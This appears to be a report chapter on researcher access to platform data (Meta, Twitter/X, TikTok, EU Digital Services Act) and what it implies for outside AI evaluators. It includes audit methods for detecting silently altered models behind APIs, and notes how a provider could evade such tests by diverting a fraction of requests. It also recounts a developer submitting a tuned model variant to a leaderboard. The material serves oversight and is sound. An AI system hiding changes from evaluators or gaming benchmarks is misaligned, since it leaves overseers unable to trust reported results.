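Meta shares decisions about researcher access with an outside reviewer. At first this was a data archive at the University of Michigan. For access to the API, the archive required approval from an ethics board, institutional signatures and evidence of technical skill, and some researchers waited a month or more. Meta (2025) announced that a French organisation, the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), would take over the reviews that December. Meta's *Get access* gives two to three weeks for CASD's review and about the same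 for Meta's own processing afterwards. Applicants for OpenAI's credits can wait longer, because OpenAI reviews applications quarterly. But CASD can only apply the eligibility rules that Meta has written, so it cannot admit commercial newspapers, which those rules exclude.

The website is free. Researchers who want the API have to work in one of two secure environments, and neither lets them take the raw data away. Meta runs one and charges nothing. The Michigan archive, SOMAR, runs the other. On 1 March 2026, SOMAR began charging $371 a month for it, plus $1,000 at the start for new users. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* specifies that the fees are per research team, so a new team pays $5,452 for its first year.

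A team that pays to use SOMAR gets more freedom to export and keep material, as well as a neutral host. According to SOMAR's *FAQ*, its staff can approve tables and summary statistics for export, while Meta's automatic export allowed graphs and code but not tables, though Meta planned to add a review process for other material. Meta's environment deletes researchers' output and local files on the first of every month. SOMAR requires researchers to delete only material that is no longer in the library, and only every 180 days. Both exempt approved projects on systemic risks in the European Union from these rules.

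The monthly deletion matters more because Meta also limits volume. Its *Frequently asked questions* allows each researcher 500,000 records in any seven days, so someone who uses the full allowance five times in a month can hold at most 2.5 million records before the environment deletes them. That is enough for many studies, but a project that follows an election campaign for six months would have to collect the same posts repeatedly.

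One good feature of the terms is that Meta does not ask to see papers before publication if they rely only on the Content Library. The library gives academics free data and freedom to publish, but it cannot support anything like Roose's daily list. Giglietto had also been sending CrowdTangle results to fact-checkers automatically three times a day. When CrowdTangle was about to close, he told Columbia Journalism Review that the new tool did not permit this.

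### Twitter's free tier and what replaced it

Twitter resembles an AI developer more closely than Facebook does, because researchers obtained its data mainly through an API whose use the company could measure and bill. Twitter had offered the API since 2006, and most uses were free. In January 2021 it created a free tier for academics. In *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*, Tornes (2021) announced that academics could search the full archive of public posts and collect up to 10 million a month, 20 times the standard allowance.

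Twitter's staff reviewed each application by hand. Applicants had to be master's students or more senior members of an academic institution, with a defined research goal and no commercial purpose. Undergraduates, independent researchers and nonprofits did not qualify, though they could still use the standard free tier. Tornes presented this as a starting point that Twitter would extend. Within two years, Elon Musk had bought the company for $44 billion and was cutting costs.

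On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later. It then changed the plan and postponed it several times. Three members of Congress asked in a letter whether approved academics would keep equivalent access (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2023). They did not, and on 29 March Twitter announced a basic tier at $100 a month for 10,000 posts. The larger packages, for businesses, cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. *Appeal to Twitter* (Floridi, Morley and Juneja, 2023) quotes the company's promise that it was "looking at new ways to continue serving" academics, who could use the new tiers in the meantime.

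In a study of the 535 members of the US Congress, the $100 basic tier would have covered about 19 posts per member per month. BetaNews' *New pricing for Twitter API access is astonishingly expensive* reported that the next tier up cost $42,000 and allowed up to 50 million posts. A $5,000 tier was added later, according to Research Professional News.

Twitter, which Musk renamed X, has since changed its prices again. It dropped the $5,000 plan and the entry-level plan, which by then cost $200 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). X now charges half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. Customers who want more than 3 million posts a month have to negotiate a private price. The price pages do not mention academics.

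| Posts collected in a month | Academic tier, 2021 | Cheapest tier announced in March 2023 | X's current price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Free | $100 | $50 |
| 3 million | Free | $42,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 million | Free | $42,000 | By private quote |

A small study is thus cheaper than it was in 2023, but one that needs a few million posts still costs more than most university groups can spend. Studies that track the same posts over time can also cost more than the prices in the table imply. X charges only once if a customer requests the same post twice in a day, but charges again the next day. Checking 10,000 posts daily for 30 days to see how they spread takes 300,000 reads and costs $1,500, compared with $50 for reading each post once.

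In 2023, five university groups that each needed the old allowance of 10 million posts could have split one $42,000-a-month package, if the contract allowed it. Each would still have paid about $100,000 a year for access that had been free.

The price increase may not have been aimed at researchers. A former employee told Sheila Dang of Reuters that Twitter ended free academic access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. But hardly any of the researchers Dang interviewed could afford the new prices, so charging researchers can't have brought in much money. Twitter could have kept a free academic tier and still charged businesses, though some businesses might then have obtained data through academics.

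### Measuring the lost research

Before the new prices took effect, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil society researchers, sent out a questionnaire to try to count the affected studies. Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing a big chunk of Internet research* (2023) reprints the resulting open letter, which lists more than 250 projects in jeopardy and at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software, that would have to end. These figures were predictions by people who wanted Twitter to reverse its decision.

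In September 2023, at Reuters' request, the Coalition emailed a survey to its more than 300 members and to several academic mailing lists, and 167 researchers answered. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with little hope of new data. So 104 of the 151 projects, or 69%, were seriously disrupted. Most respondents whose projects had stopped or paused blamed the changes to the API.

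The survey is good evidence that the new prices ended or interrupted many studies, but the 69% figure may not hold for Twitter research as a whole. Nobody knows how many people received the email, and researchers whose projects were ruined had more reason to reply. Researchers who had already left the field might never have seen the email.

Possible legal action was another concern, mentioned by 62% of respondents. X had sued a nonprofit critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that July. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a conference talk on the survey as saying that over half of the researchers cancelled projects for fear of a lawsuit. Dang's account supports only the weaker claim that they were concerned about one. The distinction matters because a cheaper API would not help a researcher who had stopped for fear of a lawsuit.

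Publication records cover many more people than a survey can. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The number of studies published annually had typically grown by 25% a year. According to Giglietto's notes on the paper, it rose by 0.6% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. At 25% annual growth, output would have reached $1.25^2 = 1.56$ times its 2022 level by 2024. Instead it reached $1.006 \times 0.87 = 0.88$ times its 2022 level, 44% below the trend.

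The whole 44% can't be attributed to the price. Growth of 25% a year could not have continued indefinitely, and some researchers may have lost interest in Twitter as its users and reputation changed. Giglietto's notes on *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024* describe a plateau and decline in research on social media generally between 2022 and 2024. That period begins before Twitter started to charge, although other platforms were also restricting access. However, much of the research published in 2024 probably used posts that researchers had downloaded while they were free, so the full effect of the price would come later.

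None of these methods can count the studies that nobody began. A doctoral student who looks up the price and chooses another subject has no cancelled project to report. Case histories and surveys therefore tend to miss the people with the least money and experience, who are the most likely to give up at the start. Grant applications and ethics board filings would reveal some of these studies, because researchers write them before collecting any data.

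Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, stopped working without access to Twitter's API. Musk himself had cited it when he complained about the number of bots on the platform. The loss also affected researchers and journalists who relied on the tool but had never paid for Twitter data or applied for access to it.

### Reddit, TikTok and YouTube

Researchers who left X went mostly to Reddit, followed by TikTok and YouTube. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who helped run the Coalition's survey, said that all three offered some API access, but much less data than Twitter had. Access was not secure on any of them, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023.

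TikTok launched an API for academic research the same year. It vets both projects and researchers, and Lukito found that having to submit projects for review made researchers hesitate. Megan Brown of New York University argued that the API's onerous terms limited its usefulness. YouTube has a programme that gives approved academics a larger API allowance than ordinary users. Both companies decide who qualifies, as Twitter did.

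Bruns sees some benefit in the dispersal, since Twitter had drawn more research than its number of users justified. But he adds that researchers still study the platforms that let them in, which may not be the most important ones. AI evaluation could develop the same bias. If one developer gives away far more credits than its rivals, outsiders will probably find more faults in its models, and the rivals' models may look safer because fewer people have tested them.

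### What went wrong in each case

Each arrangement answered the questions about vetting, payment and continuity differently.

| Arrangement | Who vetted | Who paid | Main restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Academic peer reviewers | Seven foundations | Data only as Facebook released it | Funders left in 2019; main dataset arrived in 2020 |
| CrowdTangle | Meta | Meta | Public posts only | Meta closed it in August 2024 |
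| Meta Content Library | CASD, under Meta's rules | Meta, or the team at SOMAR | No export of raw data | Still open |
| Twitter's academic tier | Twitter | Twitter | Academics only, non-commercial use | Twitter replaced it with paid tiers in 2023 |

More money would have helped with only some of these failures. At Twitter, it would have helped at least those researchers who did not fear a lawsuit, because anyone could buy the data for $42,000 a month. It would not have helped CrowdTangle's users, because Meta was not offering to sell them the tool. A commercial newspaper cannot buy access to the Content Library either, because the eligibility rules exclude it. Social Science One already had its funding while it was still waiting for the data.

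It is hard to tell whether a company is unwilling or unable to deliver access. CrowdTangle is the clearer case of unwillingness, because Meta closed a working tool that it had just extended for European elections. With Social Science One, Facebook had promised something that did not yet exist. The funders might have discovered the problem sooner if they had required a sample before inviting proposals. An AI developer that promises evaluators white-box access could test whether it can deliver by first giving one team that access to an older model.

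A sudden, steep price increase like Twitter's is less likely for ordinary access to AI models. Nobody else sells Twitter's posts, whereas AI developers compete for customers who use the same API as evaluators. A developer that multiplied its prices by a hundred would lose those customers. Competition therefore protects evaluators who pay the public price, but not those who depend on donated credits or need a model without safeguards.

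Because of Twitter's repeated delays, researchers had almost three months between the first announcement and the date planned for the new tiers, and they used the time to download posts they might need later. CrowdTangle's users had five months and could download historical data until the last day. AI evaluators cannot download a closed model, so they would need enough notice before losing access to finish the tests already under way. For an investigation of the kind METR has proposed, that means at least two months.

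## Tests of what researchers were actually given

Researchers who get and keep access can still receive something other than what they were promised. To find out, they need something to compare it with, such as a second dataset, the public website or their own copy of a model. Such comparisons have revealed missing users, false counts and altered models. They can't show how common these faults are, because researchers can't test data or models they have nothing to compare with.

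### Half of Facebook's American users

The main dataset Facebook gave Social Science One records how often people viewed, clicked on and shared web addresses. In September 2021, Facebook announced that the US figures left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had used the data for two years. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto, who noticed that the figures did not match Facebook's report on its most widely viewed content.

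Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, measured how much the flaw had changed one of their own results. They compared the dataset with data on a representative sample of people from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. In December 2018, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the Nielsen sample, 10% in the flawed dataset and 7% in the corrected one. The remaining difference came from a rule that researchers already knew about. The dataset covered only addresses that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, and people who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly. When Allen and colleagues applied the same rule to the Nielsen data, they also got 7%.

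The 100-share rule therefore multiplied the apparent share of fake news by 2.8, and the hidden error of leaving out some users multiplied it by a further 1.4. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness rather than a cover-up. But researchers couldn't adjust for the missing users, as they could for the 100-share rule, because they didn't know about them. Studies comparing politically engaged people with everyone else may have been affected more than this one.

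### Noise added for privacy

Facebook also deliberately added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done, a technique called differential privacy. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes noise that averages zero and has a different spread for each type of interaction. Noise also affected which addresses the dataset included. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), an address qualified if its public shares plus a random amount exceeded 100.

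Because the noise averages zero, totals over many addresses stay roughly right, but relationships between variables do not. Suppose a researcher uses the number of views $x$ to predict some outcome, and the true slope is $\beta$. The dataset contains $x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so an ordinary regression gives, on average,

$$\hat{\beta} \approx \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}$$

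If the noise varies as much as the real counts do, $\lambda$ is one half and the effect looks half as large as it is. Social Science One's *Analyzing Data From Facebook* warns that noise can also exaggerate a result or reverse its sign in more complicated analyses.

*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) presents a correction. In this simple case it amounts to dividing the estimate by $\lambda$, which researchers can calculate if they know how much noise Facebook added. The corrected estimates are valid but have larger standard errors, as Evans and King acknowledge. For a weak relationship, the standard error grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so when $\lambda$ is one half, a researcher needs twice as much data for the same precision. The loss of precision is negligible for links with millions of views and greatest for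 studies of small groups or obscure links.

### TikTok's Research API

TikTok's Research API is easier to check, because most of the videos it covers are also on the public website. In an early test, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales requested more than a million videos and received 577,517 (*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API*, 2024). TikTok's documentation attributes such shortfalls to videos that users have deleted or made private, so the shortfall alone does not prove that the API is faulty.

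Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence in *Beyond the margin of error* by comparing the API's figures with those on the website. Two teams with separate accounts did this for videos about tobacco and about elections. In data from before July 2024, the API regularly understated view counts by several orders of magnitude. Likes, shares and comments also differed significantly, and the API omitted some public videos.

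*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes the same fault, found while following about 400 political parties during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Some of the API's numbers looked wrong, so the team collected the same figures from the website with a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages. TikTok had fixed the view and share counts by July, after the elections. The API gave no error message, so anyone who had used it to study which parties' videos spread furthest could have reached a false conclusion without noticing.

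The repair did not bring back the missing videos. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) checked the API against about 260,000 videos from data that TikTok users had donated. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. About 36% of those were private or deleted, and repeated attempts recovered another 18%. The rest, roughly one in eight of the full set, were public but unavailable to researchers. They included advertisements, videos from Canada (which the API officially excludes) and a statement by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30 million views. Many were missing for no apparent reason.

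The difficulty arose partly because deleted videos in a batch of 100 could stop the API from returning public ones in the same batch. To rule this out, the researchers began requesting about 32,000 videos one at a time, each on two consecutive days. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, that takes 64 days.

Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, also found low view counts, but they collected their API data in April 2024, so their paper does not show that the fault returned. For *WhichTok?* (2026), Jeon, Moy and colleagues ran matching queries through the API and two scraping tools in August 2025. They got consistent results only when they asked for a particular user's videos. Hashtag and keyword searches produced substantially different sets, so the results of a study of "videos about vaccines" may depend on the tool. The comparison cannot show which tool is most accurate,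 because nobody outside TikTok has the full collection.

### What users see and what researchers can retrieve

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how many of the posts recommended to users were available to researchers. They ran an artificial account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. They estimated that researchers could get about half of the Instagram posts through the Meta Content Library and about three-quarters of the TikTok posts through TikTok's API.

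The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects an old rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. For the same set of posts, those thresholds would raise the share to at most 88.6% and 97.5%, since a post from an eligible account can be missing for other reasons.

On TikTok, deletion could account for most of the loss. By early March 2025, 23% of the recorded posts had disappeared from public view, including 46% of the political ones. Even a perfectly working API would not have returned them, and they may be the ones a study of election interference needs. The test used one account per platform, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

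Meta's library is also hard to audit. It assigns posts its own identifiers and does not let researchers look up a post by its web address, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match ambiguous cases by hand. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 pieces of information to the user's browser but provided only 100 of them through the library's API. Some of the missing ones appear, from their names, to record fact-checks or limits on a post's distribution.

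### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics design experiments on the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Meta paid for the research, and its staff handled the raw data. The academics took no money from Meta, chose the methods and controlled the interpretation of the results in the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

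Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research project as its rapporteur and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but amounted to "independence by permission", a verdict he discussed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics test new features they had devised. The academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers.

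One episode shows how this could limit a study. A team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, because another paper in the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Former Meta employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

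Another omission affected a headline result. Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual algorithmic feed, and concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as polarisation. Guess and colleagues did not report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using the Social Science One dataset, they found that the share of news views going to such sources fell by about 24% after election day.

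The period after the election covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, or 56%. If the changes caused the whole 24% drop, the algorithmic feed averaged $0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.76 = 0.87$ of its normal level of untrustworthy content during the experiment. The normal feed would then still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by about 32% instead of 41%. This rough estimate could be off in either direction, because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and a passing surge in election rumours may have distorted the 24% figure.

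Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Their experiment also fairly compared two feeds that existed at the same time. But readers could not judge how much the caution mattered without knowing that one of the feeds had changed during the experiment.

### When the model behind an API changes

AI evaluators can have the same problem, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automated monitoring of how an API behaves and how the company has configured it. Most changes can have innocent explanations. A provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money (quantization), add a hidden statistical watermark to its text, train it further or get a setting wrong.

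Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models had changed them. Anyone can download the originals for comparison. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested, including all of Perplexity's, gave replies that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. One service's replies were about as far from the published Llama model's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect replies.

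A different model is not necessarily worse, and the size of the difference only moderately predicted how much accuracy on coding tasks changed. But an evaluator who used one of these services would have published results under the wrong model's name. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the study, and that none of the companies saw the results before publication. All of Together AI's services passed.

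### How the test works

The test sends the same prompts to two services and compares the replies. If both run the same model, a reply from one service should resemble a reply from the other as closely as two replies from the same service resemble each other. The test statistic is

$$D = \bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{s}_{AB}$$

where $\bar{s}_{AA}$ and $\bar{s}_{BB}$ are the average similarities between pairs of replies within each set, and $\bar{s}_{AB}$ is the average similarity between the sets.

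Suppose an auditor asks a reference model and an API to name a fruit, ten times each. The reference model answers "apple" six times and "pear" four times, while the API answers "apple" nine times and "pear" once. A pair of replies scores 1 if they are identical and 0 if they differ. Among the 90 ordered pairs within each set, 42 match for the reference model and 72 for the API, so the average scores are 0.47 and 0.80. Between the sets, 58 of 100 pairs match, so the average is 0.58. Therefore $D = 0.47 + 0.80 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.11$.

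To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly mixes all 20 replies, deals them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates $D$. About 30% of these shuffles give a value of at least 0.11, so the auditor has no good evidence of a difference. With 100 replies from each service in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would reach the observed value. A benchmark that always takes the model's most likely answer would not detect the difference at any sample size, because both services would return "apple".

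Gao and colleagues collected ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and compared longer replies position by position instead of looking only for exact matches. In simulations, this test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77%. It also detected models that had been further trained on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, even though the prompts were extracts from Wikipedia. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

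The main limitation is that the auditor needs reference replies for comparison. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the API, but according to *DiFR* (2025), it typically compares that reply with 100 from a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with Claude or GPT. An evaluator can still compare a closed model's replies with its earlier ones, or compare the replies that two accounts receive.

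A provider could also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts a share $q$ of requests, the expected value of $D$ shrinks by a factor of $q^2$, and the auditor needs roughly $1/q^2$ times as many replies. Diverting a tenth of them would make the test about 100 times as expensive. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for tests that need few queries and use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so that the provider cannot single them out.

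### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A developer can also create a mismatch by submitting a special version for testing. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people choose between replies from two anonymous models. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download.

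Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", but LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and changed its rules. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The leaderboard had correctly measured what people thought of the customised model, but the result did not apply to the model they could use. LMArena could show the difference because Meta had published the ordinary version. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to compare leaderboard replies with replies from the paid API.

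### Failed runs and request limits

Failed requests can make results misleading even when evaluators have the right model. *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* (Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler, 2024) reported that recurring server errors made some past periods difficult or impossible to study. In tests of AI agents, errors affect long tasks most. If each request has a 0.1% chance of an error from which the scaffold cannot recover, about 1% of ten-step rollouts and 39% of 500-step rollouts would break down.

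An evaluator who counts those rollouts as failures will underestimate what the model can do on long tasks. Leaving them out can also bias the result, because the remaining rollouts tend to be the ones that finished quickly. It is safest to repeat them and publish how many broke down at each task length, though repeating them uses more tokens. A developer that donates credits could help by refunding the credits spent on requests that fail on its side.

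Request limits can prevent a study that the evaluator could otherwise afford. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts takes 30,000 rollouts in which it never appears. With 100 steps per rollout and one request per step, that is three million requests, which would take about three weeks of continuous running at 100 requests a minute.

### What an evaluator should be able to verify

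Evaluators should be able to request a fixed version of a model by an identifier that always refers to that version. The identifier needs to cover the model, its safeguards, any hidden instructions and the default settings, because each of these can change a score. Evaluators also need a way to test that they received the version they requested, because an identifier doesn't guarantee it, as the altered Llama services showed.

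Evaluators also need dated notice of changes. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes, so nobody can properly correct the experiment. An AI developer may have to fix a dangerous flaw before telling anyone, but it can record the date and tell evaluators afterwards. In the meantime, evaluators can send the same 25 prompts at the start and end of a study and run the equality test on the replies. If the model has changed, they can report the two periods separately.

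Evaluators should be able to check that they have the same model as the public. They can buy an ordinary account that the developer does not associate with them and compare its replies with those from their evaluation account. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 250 replies of 50 tokens to prompts of similar length would cost about 60 cents per account, plus the cost of any reasoning before each reply. The prompts should include some that might trigger safeguards, since two accounts could receive identical answers about Wikipedia articles but very different ones about hacking.

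If an evaluator is given a version that never refuses, its replies to dangerous prompts are meant to differ from the standard version's. Harmless prompts can help to show whether the underlying model is the same, provided the developer only switched off filters outside the model. If the developer retrained the model to stop refusing, replies to harmless prompts may change too, just as training on code changed the Wikipedia replies. The test cannot distinguish this retraining from a substituted model, so the evaluator would need the developer to disclose what it had changed.

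## Laws and court cases on researcher access to platforms

When Twitter announced the end of its free academic tier in early 2023, researchers had no legal right to the data. That August, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to give them a right to data from the largest platforms. The United States has no equivalent, and researchers there have needed the law mainly to defend themselves against platforms that object to their work. Statutes don't show whether researchers get the access they are entitled to, and court records cover only the disputes that somebody could afford to bring. For the DSA, counts of applications and first-hand accounts supply some of the missing evidence.

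### Who can become a vetted researcher

Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires about 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, such as what individual users saw or the results of its internal experiments. To get this non-public data, applicants must become vetted researchers by meeting seven conditions:

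- They belong to a research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who is funding the research.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal information.
- They need the data they request, for the period they request, and the request is proportionate to their purpose.
- They will use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures a platform takes against them.
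- They commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being. These risks cover most research on the social effects of platforms, but not a study whose only aim is to improve a research method.

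A research organisation can be a university or another body that mainly does scientific research, as long as it is nonprofit, reinvests its profits in research or has a public-interest mission. A commercial newspaper would not normally qualify. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, applicants can be based outside the EU, but they have to study risks within it.

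### The route to non-public data

Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is established, but only the platform's home regulator can approve an application. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time.

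The procedure started in late October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) came into force. The regulation is a delegated act, a set of rules that the Commission adopts to fill in the details of a law. It created an online portal for applications and requires each platform to publish a catalogue of the data it holds. Researchers can also ask for data that the catalogue omits. For example, they can request the results of tests on new features or records of changes to a content moderation system.

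If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that describes the data, how the platform must provide it, and when access begins and ends. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it has to propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions.

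A platform that disagrees with the regulator's answer can ask for mediation. The regulator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. Either side can also go to court at any time. The law firm Matheson's briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains how a platform could challenge a request under Irish law.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
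| Decision on the application | Platform's home regulator | 80 working days, or longer if justified |
| Request for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decision on the changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Regulator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Regulator and platform | 40 working days |

If every step takes the full time allowed, the procedure lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. That excludes extensions, lawsuits and the time the platform is then given to deliver the data.

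### Security and costs

The regulator can have the platform send researchers a copy of the data, or require them to use a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate account, log all access and provide enough computing power for the project.

Some of the delegated act's other rules address problems that researchers had with the companies' own programmes. A platform cannot make vetted researchers delete or refresh data, or restrict their use of standard software in ways that hinder the research, unless the regulator's reasoned request says so. Meta would therefore need the regulator's agreement for its monthly deletion of researchers' files. Platforms must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, including changelogs. A changelog might have alerted readers of the 2020 election studies to Facebook's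 emergency changes to its algorithm.

The act's only rule on costs is that the platform pays for mediation. It does not specify who pays for a secure environment or whether a platform may charge for preparing data, and it provides no money for the research. A regulator could keep costs down by choosing an environment that is free to researchers. The regulator must choose conditions that allow the research to succeed, so applicants could argue that an unaffordable fee breaks the rules. But the act does not require the regulator to consider what applicants can afford.

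### The first year of applications

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, still no application had been approved, according to notes Bruns published on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, 2026).

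One report from the same month seems to contradict this. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-generated search summaries. But the AlgorithmWatch press release they link to announces only that the group was requesting the data.

The standard deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications by about 10 September. For each one, unless the applicant had withdrawn, the regulator must have refused it, extended the deadline or missed the deadline. Outsiders cannot tell how many applications fall into each group, because the rules require the portal to publish only the requests that regulators send to platforms.

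*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one refused application in detail. The two researchers and a colleague wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's API, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of the seven conditions.

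The team accepts that some of the failures were its own mistakes. All three members worked at Dutch universities, but they could not prove it to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator now tells applicants to use English or Irish. It also wanted stronger justification for the data and time frames, more evidence of security, and a clearer account of what the team could publish without exposing personal data.

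The regulator's remaining objection was that the team had not explained its independence from commercial interests in enough detail. This is harder to defend on the facts the team reports, because the delegated act gives a simple declaration as an example of sufficient evidence. The team's declaration may have been unclear, but readers can't check this because the team has not published the full application.

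Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They had applied before it published its guidance, and they had prepared their application like a bid for a research grant, whereas the regulator was making a legal decision that somebody could challenge in court. There is a good case for strictness, because the data can reveal what individuals watched and how a platform's defences work, and if a court overturned an early approval, later applicants would probably find it harder to get one. But two members of this team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and the team still failed five conditions, so most first-time applicants are likely to struggle.

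Preparing an application is expensive, though filing it is not. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer, information security staff and data managers from the start. A team from several universities may also need a contract that settles who is liable for a data breach. Weller adds that applicants need to meet international information security standards and file a separate application for each platform they want to study.

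Regulators are short of staff too. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August that the German government planned no additional posts for its regulator's work on platforms, although the regulator had far fewer staff than it was estimated to need. Ireland's regulator makes the final decision on most platforms, so its workload is probably a bigger problem for applicants. More staff would shorten the queue but would not by themselves make an inadequate application acceptable.

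### The right to public data

Article 40(12) is less demanding of researchers. It requires platforms to give them publicly accessible data from their service without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers do not need to belong to a research organisation, so staff at other nonprofits can qualify. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study systemic risks.

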